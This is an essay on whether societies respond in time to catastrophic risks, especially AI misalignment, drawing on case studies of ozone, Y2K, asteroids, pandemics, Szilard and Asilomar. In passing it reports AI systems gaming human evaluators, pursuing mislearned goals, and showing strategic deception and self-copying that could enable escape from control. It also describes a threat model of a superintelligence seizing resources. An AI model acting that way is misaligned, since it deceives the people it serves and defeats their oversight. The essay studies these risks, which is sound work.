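# Whether catastrophic risks are addressed in time, and when research on them gets funded

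## The question, and the argument for relying on a later response

The case for waiting is the argument that no special early effort is needed against a grave threat, because people will respond adequately once the threat is near. It can be made about almost any danger, but it matters most for those that could end humanity, because a society that waited too long would get no second attempt. One early written version, from 2013, concerns advanced artificial intelligence.

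An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based the definition on a distinction between endurable disasters, which people can recover from or live with, and terminal ones, which kill their victims or cripple them for good. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as a terminal risk to humankind as a whole, which excludes even a horrible world war if it is fought with conventional weapons. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) lists three ways besides extinction that humanity could lose its future: it could stagnate for ever, reach the height of its technological powers in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach them in good shape and ruin its prospects later. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually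 whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. This is difficult because developers train a modern system by adjusting it until it scores well on examples, rather than writing out its behaviour by hand, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe two ways this goes wrong. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect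 a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The worry about catastrophe is that failures like the one with the misplaced coin, which harmed nobody, could persist in systems that people can no longer overrule. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, suggest that humans might be no more able to negotiate with a superintelligent machine than chimpanzees are with humans. On their account, almost any final goal, even settling a mathematical conjecture, would give the machine a reason to take resources that people depend on, whether or not it was hostile. The experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite disagree about how seriously to take this. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

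### Three questions that people run together

It is easy to confuse whether society will respond to a catastrophic risk, whether it will respond in time, and when someone who already cares about the risk should spend money or working years on it. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), a research note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly able as people), combines a forecast about policy-makers and a decision about how much effort to put into the risk in one sentence.

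Governments may spend heavily on a problem and still finish too late, so confidence that they will respond does not settle whether they will respond in time. This holds even if Stefan Schubert is right that people suffer from "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how far others will act to avoid a disaster they see coming. Similarly, a donor who is sure that billions will arrive in fifteen years would not know from that alone what to do with her own money. The later funding might make her contribution pointless, or it might make it unusually valuable if she pays for groundwork that later work will depend on and that more money cannot speed up.

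### Muehlhauser's argument for hope

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, put the case for waiting into steps in a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, wanted to know whether the world could trust its leading decision-makers ("elites", in his shorthand) to handle human-level AI without the special efforts that Bostrom and the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary. He credited the basic structure of the hopeful answer to Carl Shulman, who, he said, did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse it either. It goes roughly like this:

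1. If visible signals precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals probably will precede it.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, the creation of AI will go fine.

Muehlhauser gave some support for each step. He argued that elites respond to signals by citing the effective measures against asteroids, the large sums spent on climate change, and the stake that selfish people have in surviving AI but may not have in a stable climate. He argued that signals will come because conceptual advances often need years of tweaking, and because performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly improved smoothly. He supported the claim that things would go fine afterwards by noting that leaders can find good experts by crude markers such as Nobel prizes, that arms races may not be insurmountable, and that early AI systems might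 help to solve the safety problems of later ones.

Muehlhauser called the argument rough and, as stated, not deductively valid. One weakness is that each step can be probable while the chance that all of them hold is only about even. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the claim in step 2 is true, an 80% chance that elites act given signals, and an 80% chance that their measures work if they act. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance of a good outcome could be higher, since things might go well by some other route.

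He also gave three reasons for taking little comfort from it. Elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that no visible signals would precede AI. And he expected any measures elites took to be insufficient.

Muehlhauser's post cites climate change both as a reason for hope, because it attracts large resources, and as a reason for concern, because elites failed to navigate it wisely. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a problem can get a response that isn't good enough. As written, his argument for hope moves from "elites will take measures" to "all will be well" without considering how long the measures take.

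### Four premises

Putting the clock back in, and adding a line of defence that the 2013 version leaves out, gives four premises:

- The warning premise: clear signs of the threat will appear while there is still time to act.
- The response premise: those signs will bring enough money and work.
- The research premise: people can turn late money and work into a working solution in the time left.
- The correction premise: people can put right afterwards whatever prevention misses.

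A plan to prevent a catastrophe by responding later rests on three premises: warning signs will appear, people will respond to them, and the research they then fund will finish in time. Without warning or response, the late effort never starts, and if the research takes longer than the time remaining, even lavish spending won't prevent the catastrophe. Among Muehlhauser's doubts, the 10% chance of no signals counts against the warning premise, inaction despite warning against the response premise, and insufficient measures mostly against the research premise. Prevention could still succeed with one of the three missing, through luck or early work, but luck is not a reason to wait, and people who argue for waiting consider early work unnecessary.

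Unlike the other three premises, the correction premise is a fallback, and where it holds it can replace all of them. People have relied on later correction for most of the hazards they have learnt to manage. Cars crashed and factories leaked, and people changed the rules afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson's case for waiting relies on this kind of adaptation. But the fallback is available only if the harm is survivable. Bostrom rejects the reactive approach to existential risks (watch what happens, limit the damage, learn from it) because nobody would be left in a position to learn.

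"Survivable" has to mean more here than that some people are still alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population with one that kills everyone, and thought the difference between those two far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. After the 99% war, some correction may still be possible, though a dreadful one. But in some of Bostrom's non-extinction cases, plenty of people survive and the correction premise still fails, because a future counts as irremediably flawed partly because nobody can feasibly fix it later. People can correct smaller failures on the way to a catastrophe, and may learn from them that something worse is coming, but they still have to prevent the catastrophe itself.

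### Lead time and response time

Call the time between the first clear sign of a threat and the last moment at which anyone can prevent it the lead time. Call the time that people need to recognise the threat, fund the work, do it and put the result to use the response time. Then a late response succeeds only if

lead time ≥ response time, where response time = recognition + funding + research + deployment.

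The lead time can end well before anyone gets hurt. If a developer publishes the full parameters of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them, so the last chance to prevent the harm may be the day before publication. A society can also gain years of lead time by slowing the technology down, if it recognises the threat soon enough.

Recognizing a risk from AI can be slow, partly because people disagree about what counts as a clear sign. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of traits that could let an AI system escape its developers' control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. The review appeared in October 2026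 but covers systems available up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues acknowledge were already a generation behind the frontier. They warn that assessments may systematically lag in this way. They also think researchers may never get evidence about the most dangerous traits that carries over to the real world, because no responsible experiment could produce it.

Even with a large budget, a response can take longer than the time available, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the first clear sign of a threat comes in 2040 and the last moment to prevent it is 2052, a lead time of 12 years. Governments take 3 years to agree that the threat is real and 2 to fund a programme, and deploying a finished solution takes another 3, which leaves 4 years for research. On a modest budget, the research takes 10 years. A budget ten times as large cuts this to 6 but no further, because the work has six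 year-long steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.

| Invented case | Recognition | Funding | Research | Deployment | Response time | Ready in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest late budget | 3 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 18 years | 2058 |
| Tenfold late budget | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 14 years | 2054 |
| Tenfold late budget, three steps done before 2040 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 years | 2051 |

The tenfold budget misses by two years, and a hundredfold budget would miss by the same two. What rescues the programme is a small group that worked through the first three steps before there was any clear sign to point to. With a lead time of 20 years, on the other hand, even the modest budget would have finished with two years to spare, and whoever advised waiting would have been right. So the inequality favours neither side until somebody has estimates to put into it. (It is also a simplification: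 the stages can overlap, which shortens the total, and a false start in the research lengthens it.)

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policy-makers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too soon, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. They add that managing a potential loss of control over AI could require substantial advance preparation, even though the risk is uncertain. In the example's terms, they suspect that the research or deployment figure is large.

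### Who has leaned which way

In June 2013 Muehlhauser followed his post with *Elites and AI* (2013), a collection of opinions on whether elites will manage that he and two MIRI interns had happened to find. His own answer is "probably not", and he cautions that the sample represents no particular group. All the statements date from 2013 or earlier, but they are still useful for seeing where people disagree, since the pessimists do not all doubt the same premise.

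The economist James Miller worries that two rival powers may hurry even when both know that haste could destroy the world. Each would gain by moving fast if the other went slowly, and would rather not lose the race if the other went fast. Hanson answered that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely. The cryptographer Wei Dai can imagine elites scrambling at the last minute to slow AI down and research ways of controlling it, but expects that this would probably come too late to make a difference. The philosopher Ken Taylor expected people to make a mess of AI, as he thought they had with nuclear technology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was encouraged that the United States had once given up biological weapons unilaterally, but he feared that people who do the right thing only after trying everything else may no longer have the chance.

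Among the optimists, Anna Salamon of MIRI thought that AI was probably not close, that people would have done more thinking by the time it came, and that nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was impressed that only two of the world's many thousands of nuclear weapons had ever been used. Paul Christiano gave the most detailed argument. He expected that it would become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that broadly human-level AI was coming, and that competent researchers would shift to relevant work as this became clear. He also expected each hard problem of control to follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. If the problems do arrive in that order, people will have done much of the research on less capable systems before the dangerous ones exist, and the remaining work will not take long. Muehlhauser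 notes that Christiano also described what could go wrong.

MIRI then turned to historical cases, which Sinick researched. The MIRI note of September 2013 lists six features that would make a past case comparable to advanced AI, one of which is that adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance. The cases provided little evidence on that feature. Sinick had not looked deeply enough at the 2008 financial crisis to tell how much advance work averting it would have taken, and most of the effort against smallpox had come before anyone announced the eradication campaign. Though an optimist, he concluded that the run of poor decisions before 2008 posed "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal successfully with the risk from AI.

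## Whether societies sleepwalk into disasters

Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that sleepwalk bias is common among forecasters, which would make their predictions too gloomy even when the dangers are real. This claim is part of the support for the response premise.

### Schubert's claim

Schubert's examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and resource shortages, and the Year 2000 computer problem. He thinks catastrophe was possible in most or all of these cases, and that people prevented it through determination and ingenuity.

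He proposes two causes. Extending a trend is easier than reasoning about how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and people are 90% likely to act. The correct warning is then 60%, while the correct prediction is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5%. Anyone who mistakes the warning for a prediction will overestimate the risk nearly sixfold.

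Forecasters could avoid the confusion by labelling their warnings as warnings, but Schubert suggests that they may predict disaster outright because that gets more people to act. Everybody knows that people will take some action, so "disaster unless we act" doesn't alarm anyone much. A flat prediction of disaster is more frightening, so more people act and the prediction turns out false.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a post on the blog Unfolding Atlas, applies the idea in its title to climate scientists, who tend to sound more alarming in popular media than in their papers. If they factored in the policies that their warnings will prompt, the warnings might become too mild to prompt those policies. The post recommends conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each way society might respond. This could also clear up some disagreements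 about AI. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and 10% may agree about the technology and disagree only about how hard companies and governments will try to prevent a catastrophe.

A reader of the post objected that there is usually no paradox, because a forecaster can often find a number that stays accurate after she announces it. Suppose the real chance of disaster is 0.6 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the chance she announces. If she announces 60%, people take fright and the real chance falls to 30%. If she announces 10%, they relax and it rises to 55%. If she announces 40%, the real chance is also 40%. Such a match, called a fixed point, must exist whenever the real chance varies continuously with the announced one. Budget votes often don't meet this condition. If a parliament pays for prevention only when the announced risk is above 30%, and the money cuts the real risk from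 50% to 10%, no announced risk can match the real one.

The 10% announcement in the smooth case illustrates Schubert's warning that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating. He thought it would be dangerous to let the idea of sleepwalk bias reduce efforts against existential risk, given the stakes and how few people were working on it. He also acknowledged that people who had studied these risks for years might have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it.

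### The stronger claim, and when people do sleepwalk

Scott Adams, the cartoonist behind *Dilbert*, made the bolder claim that humanity finds a way out whenever it sees a slow disaster coming. He called this the Law of Slow-Moving Disasters, and his examples include the food shortages that Thomas Malthus predicted, running out of oil, and nuclear war. When a commenter raised Adams's law, Schubert distinguished his own view from it. He said that sleepwalk bias is one reason to think people are too pessimistic about disasters, but that other reasons may outweigh it. He was willing to grant that people might, on balance, be too optimistic about existential risk.

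A single counterexample refutes Adams, and commenters on Schubert's post offered several. One was the crisis before the First World War, which diplomats failed to stop even though it lasted more than a month. The commenters also disputed Adams's examples of success. The Cold War ended because the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, which is hardly an example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. A report from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues the opposite of Adams, that slow problems seldom move people to act because human brains did not evolve to notice large, slow threats. Neither generalisation holds across the four cases below, where some slow threats drew early action and others did not.

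To refute Schubert, one would have to count forecasts and find that people wrongly expect action at least as often as they wrongly expect inaction. The First World War is not enough, because it shows only that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, which he never denied.

He later added five conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
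2. It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who matter cannot easily observe it. He gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example and artificial general intelligence as a possible one.
3. People can see it, but it does not feel pressing enough to displace their immediate concerns, as with climate change.
4. Conflict gets in the way, or each party would rather leave the cost to the others.
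5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

The first two and, in a way, the third concern seeing the disaster in time, and the last two concern being able to act once people see it. Schubert guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between these situations, so they predict roughly the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere when the real amount varies a great deal.

Schubert has since said that there is "an element of sleepwalk bias in the AI risk debate". He was criticizing a story by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn about the coming decades, in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't fear that one will lead to a wave of others, but that they would be much more frightened by harm from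 a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that events had proved Schubert right. He listed President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety, a congressional hearing, and a statement in which leading AI scientists warned of extinction, all of which came while AI was still relatively harmless. These events are good evidence that people notice the risk, but weaker evidence that their responses will last, since President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Barnett still thought it plausible that the world would act aggressively against the risk, but that governments would design the measures so badly that they had little effect on the chance of extinction.

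### Why history is hard to score

A prevented disaster is hard to distinguish from one that was never going to happen, because in both cases somebody raises the alarm, others spend money, and no disaster follows. Telling them apart requires evidence of what would have happened without the spending, such as damage in places that did nothing, or later research showing whether the danger was real. Such evidence exists for some of the cases below, but it is rarely conclusive.

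Schubert and his critics also both rely on examples that people remember because they were dramatic. A sample drawn from memory leaves out warnings that officials quietly dealt with and warnings that everybody forgot because nothing came of them, so it may be biased in either direction. One commenter proposed gathering a representative sample of warnings and checking how each turned out, though he said this would be hard to do.

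We can learn little from survival alone about how well people handle extinction threats, because only survivors can look back. Suppose that one species faces a 1% risk of extinction every century and another faces a 20% risk. The first has about a 90% chance of lasting ten centuries and the second about 11%, but historians who survive that long in either species will see the same record of no extinctions. The evidence therefore has to come from disasters that people could survive, where even a late response could save something.

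### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Rowland told MIT Technology Review that to someone off the street it "seemed ludicrous" for deodorant to have global effects. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in 1978 in most spray cans, which by Rowland's account had used roughly two-thirds of all CFCs. Progress then slowed as atmospheric models became more complicated in the early 1980s and doubts about the science grew. In 1985 British scientists found a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. Ravishankara, Velders and colleagues (2021) call it arguably the most successful global environmental treaty in history.

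The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr (2012) disputes the usual account of the ozone issue, in which the science became certain, the public demanded action, governments negotiated, and industry then invented substitutes. His essay for Dialogue Earth cites the official UN history of the issue, which found very few news stories about it in four major countries from 1977 to 1985, when governments worked out much of the policy. The *New York Times* ran about twenty stories in 1982, more than ten leading newspapers together ran in any other year. If this is right, salience with voters, the third of Schubert's conditions, mattered less than one would expect.

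Business interests mattered more. The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and at first resisted regulation. According to the Rapid Transition Alliance, it came to support the treaty partly because it could export alternatives to Europe, and the American spray-can ban had already spurred work on those alternatives. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's interests, the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home together shaped the treaty. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a worldwide limit was likely to give the few large producers a better market for their replacements.

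Most of the shared public money came after the treaty. In 1990 governments set up the Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries give up the gases, with $240 million for its first three years. According to IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*, in 2023 they agreed a budget of just under $1 billion for the next three years, the largest up to then. Delegates at a UNEP meeting in July 2026 discussed an expert panel's estimates for 2027–2029, which start at $1.2 billion. Governments take up the funding in Kigali in November 2026. Much of the recent money is also meant to limit climate change, because some of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be strong greenhouse gases.

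People acted too late to prevent the ozone hole but early enough to prevent far worse damage. CFCs persist in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 state until about 2066. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the ozone treaties with avoiding 63 million cataract cases. Anyone in 1974 who had projected the growth of CFCs and assumed no reaction would have been badly wrong, as Schubert would predict. But the world took thirteen years to agree on a treaty, and the damage was visible before it did. The delay was tolerable because the harm built up gradually and people could live through it.

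### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. A computer using these dates might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension, reject a valid card or shut down. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971, but hardly anyone acted on it for two decades. Most programmers assumed that somebody would replace their software long before 2000. In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager revived the warning in the trade press, and large organisations began to spend seriously on the problem from about 1995.

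Governments and businesses then spent heavily on fixing the Y2K bug. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at around $100 billion, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. Some systems still failed on or after 1 January 2000, but the failures did not cause a wider collapse. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy-satellite data for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

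Many people concluded that the Y2K computer problem had been a hoax or a panic. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had started late, spent much less, and come through about as well. This is the best available evidence that some of the money was wasted. It doesn't show that all of it was, because the late starters relied less on old custom-written software and could buy products that firms elsewhere had already repaired. The work also found real faults, which engineers could confirm by setting a test machine's clock forward to 2000 and watching it fail.

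The ability to test was one reason for the good result, and the fixed date was another. Every manager knew exactly when the problem would arrive and that nobody could postpone it, so each could work out the latest sensible time to start. Organisations also bore the costs of their own inaction. A bank that ignored the bug would lose money and face lawsuits from its customers, so it had little reason to wait for anyone else. Finally, although the repair was tedious, programmers knew how to do it from the start. Organisations wasted more than 20 of the about 29 years available and still finished, because they could divide the remaining work among thousands of people.

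### Asteroids

Of the four cases, only a large enough asteroid impact could plausibly cause human extinction on its own. In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs. A few astronomers with tiny budgets were already searching for objects near the Earth, and in 1992 a NASA working group proposed a systematic survey. Two years later astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA accepted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough that an impact could endanger civilisation worldwide.

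It reached that goal by about 2011, with a search budget of only around $4 million a year for most of the period. None of the objects it found was on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The survey increased lead time, because astronomers who know an asteroid's orbit can often predict a collision decades ahead. An uncatalogued asteroid might give days of warning or none.

The response to smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across, which could destroy a large city or a region, by the end of 2020. NASA missed the deadline and as of 2026 has found fewer than half. The money came later than the instruction. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's budget for planetary defence roughly doubled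 the following year, to about $40 million, and was around $150 million by 2019. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft, DART, into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about 33 minutes. The mission cost about $325 million. A European probe, Hera, is due there late in 2026 to inspect the result. NASA's next large step is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will cost more than $1 billion and should launch by mid-2028.

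The record on asteroids is mixed evidence on whether societies sleepwalk into disasters. People acted against a remote threat that had killed nobody in modern times, and they dealt with its worst form first. But the work cost very little, the astronomers who pressed for it wanted to survey the sky anyway, and the impacts on Jupiter and the Chelyabinsk meteor demonstrated the danger. People were also lucky that a kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth only about once in half a million years, so putting the survey off for another century would almost certainly have done no harm.

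### Pandemic budgets

Pandemics are much more frequent than large asteroid impacts, but budgets for preventing them have risen mostly after outbreaks. An H5N1 bird flu virus killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997. After it spread through Asia, President Bush asked Congress in November 2005 for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and Congress granted most of it over the following year. The United States provided another $5.4 billion in emergency money in late 2014 in response to an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Ordinary budgets shrank between these emergencies. The main federal programme for preparing hospitals fell from more than $500 million a year in the early 2000s to about $275 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation.

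Governments spent trillions of dollars responding to COVID-19, and funding for vaccine research surged. This money went to fighting a disaster that had already begun, and enthusiasm for preventing another faded in less than two years. In September 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion programme, spread over seven to ten years, to prepare the country for the next pandemic, and in 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress funded neither. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding for preparedness. The fund that governments opened at the World Bank for this purpose in 2022 raised around $2 billion in total in its first year or so.

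In March 2025 the US health department moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health authorities, though courts blocked part of this. In August it began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines for a new virus faster than any other type. The WHO's members approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth smaller than its planners had proposed. In January 2026 the United States, long the WHO's largest funder, left the organisation.

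Some of the cancelled money had been for COVID-19 itself, so the cuts overstate how much preparedness was lost. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a terrible enough experience teaches people to prepare. Nobody knows the date of the next pandemic, and large companies have no substitute product to sell. The people who would benefit most from preparation mostly don't know it. COVID-19 removed any doubt that pandemics happen, but it left these other obstacles in place, and in the United States it added a political quarrel over vaccines and public health.

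| Case | First public warning | First serious money | Result | What hastened or delayed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1990, for the shared fund: $240 million over three years | Treaty in 1987; recovery over Antarctica expected around 2066 | Substitutes, DuPont's interest, the hole of 1985 |
| Year 2000 problem | 1971 | About 1995: some $100 billion in the United States | Minor failures | Fixed date, known repair, owners bore their own losses |
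| Asteroids | 1980 | 1998 for the large ones, at about $4 million a year; far more after 2013 | Most large objects found by 2011, under half of the middling ones by 2026 | Very low cost, keen astronomers, visible impacts |
| Pandemics | 1997, for H5N1 | 2005: request for $7.1 billion | Trillions spent after COVID-19 struck; preparedness cut in 2025 and 2026 | No date, scattered beneficiaries, attention that fades |

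(The sums are not comparable line by line. The Year 2000 figure covers private repairs across a whole economy, for instance, while the ozone figure leaves out what chemical companies spent on substitutes.)

### Szilard and Asilomar

The four cases mostly concern institutions that acted once a danger had become official. A separate question is whether a few people can do something useful long before that. A group of researchers who studied this question for MIRI thought AI safety's prospects looked unusually poor. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists six features that make early efforts look unpromising: the risk is novel, few eminent scientists are concerned, the prediction is complex, the solution is useful for little else, there is almost no feedback, and work starts at least fifteen years ahead. Few successful efforts seem to have had all six. That could mean such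 efforts fail, or only that people rarely make them.

Katja Grace looked for precedents, and her best candidate was the physicist Leo Szilard. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission and eleven years before the first atomic bomb. In 1936, after the War Office had turned him down, he persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which gives the conclusions of Grace's study, credits him with several important and correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that a bomb might matter in the conflict with Germany.

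Szilard's actions were less successful than his predictions. It is unclear whether he meant his patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and on Grace's account it did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace pointed out to Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, that a patent is an odd way to keep a secret because it normally makes an invention public. Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to keep physicists from publishing sensitive results worked better for a time. It largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to withhold a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, which led several governments to start weapons programmes. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American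 project.

Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German bomb programme in expectation, though this may have mattered little because the programme was far behind for other reasons. *Are you really in a race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the race Szilard and his colleagues feared was an illusion, since Germany decided against a full-scale project in 1942, and that acting on that fear mainly sped up a dangerous technology. Although Szilard foresaw the threat more than a decade ahead, it's still hard to say whether his actions left the world better off.

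The conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975 has a better reputation. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from a bacterium. The obvious next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg put the experiment on hold. In 1973 a new method made such combinations far easier. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and every laboratory complied. The conference ended the pause and drafted safety guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding.

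*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that scientists at the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA did not anticipate a danger and head it off, although people sometimes cite the meeting as an example of this. The risks they discussed were "overwhelmingly immediate" because they came from experiments that scientists already knew how to do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years off. She found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years in advance, or that early research had helped anyone prepare for it. The dangers also turned out to be close to non-existent, though scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known this at the time.

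Asilomar is fairly good evidence that people can act fast on a risk, though it is poor evidence that they act early. Berg's colleagues took the risks seriously even though they called them speculative and thought many of them improbable. Grace traces this to several causes. The field was small, and its leading figures led the effort. One funder paid for most of the research and could enforce the guidelines. The scientists feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves, and on the last night a law professor alarmed them by explaining that they might be liable if somebody got hurt. Companies also followed the guidelines, though nobody could compel them to.

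Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, but gives an example of why that may not be enough. Suppose that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. The procedures would halve the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month. She also found that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

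### What AI misalignment shares with the successes

AI misalignment has some of the features that helped society address earlier risks. A few companies build the most capable systems, as a few made most of the world's CFCs, so regulators have few companies to deal with. Those companies also lose money when their products deceive customers or delete their files, which gives them a reason to fix everyday misbehaviour, much as banks had a reason to fix the Y2K bug. Expert support for addressing the risk has grown as well. In 2015, Grace wrote that AI researchers seldom led action on AI risk and that eminent scientists had worried more about recombinant DNA. Eight years later, Barnett cited a warning about extinction signed by many leading AI scientists.

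Nobody can calculate when the first AI system capable of escaping human control will arrive. In 1997, by contrast, any company could work out how many months it had left to repair its software for the year 2000, and astronomers can calculate when a known asteroid will reach Earth. Without a date, no year is obviously the last safe one to begin preparing, so a manager or minister can always defend waiting another year. Pandemic preparedness has the same difficulty, and it's the clearest failure of the four.

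The lack of a known remedy may matter even more. In 1971, programmers already knew how to store a four-digit year. Spray cans worked without CFCs, and telescopes existed when NASA started counting asteroids. In each case the argument was mostly about whether to pay. But researchers have no proven method of aligning systems more capable than people, so the problem falls under Schubert's fifth condition. If a solution didn't reduce performance, commercial interest might spread it as quickly as it spread CFC substitutes. If the safe system were slower or less capable than the unsafe one, each company would have a reason to hope its rivals adopted it first.

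Testing is also harder for AI. Engineers could test for the Y2K bug by moving a clock forward, and NASA could practise deflecting an asteroid that threatened nobody. Developers can test AI systems for many kinds of bad behaviour, but Uuk and colleagues warn that they may not be able to test for the most dangerous traits. A company might therefore pass every available test and still not know whether it had solved the problem.

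Responses to catastrophic risks also differ in how much incomplete cooperation they can survive. The Montreal Protocol could give poorer countries extra years to phase out CFCs because each tonne of gas did only a little more damage to the ozone layer. Szilard's secrecy campaign could fail if even one physicist wanted to publish. Misalignment might resemble either case, depending on whether many systems do harm gradually or a single system can do it all at once. If a single system can, the nearest precedent is the pause before Asilomar, which needed every laboratory to comply and got that compliance. But the pause lasted only about seven months, in a small field with one dominant funder and little commercial competition, and the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that scientists would find such a consensus harder to reach today.

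## Why money to prevent catastrophe comes late, and why it might come anyway

Economists call safety from a global catastrophe a public good, because no country can keep it from the others and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's. If one government pays to stop a pandemic, countries that paid nothing escape it too. Each country therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and together they buy less safety than they would all like. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt the response premise, and it applies even when everybody understands the danger.

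### Who bears the loss

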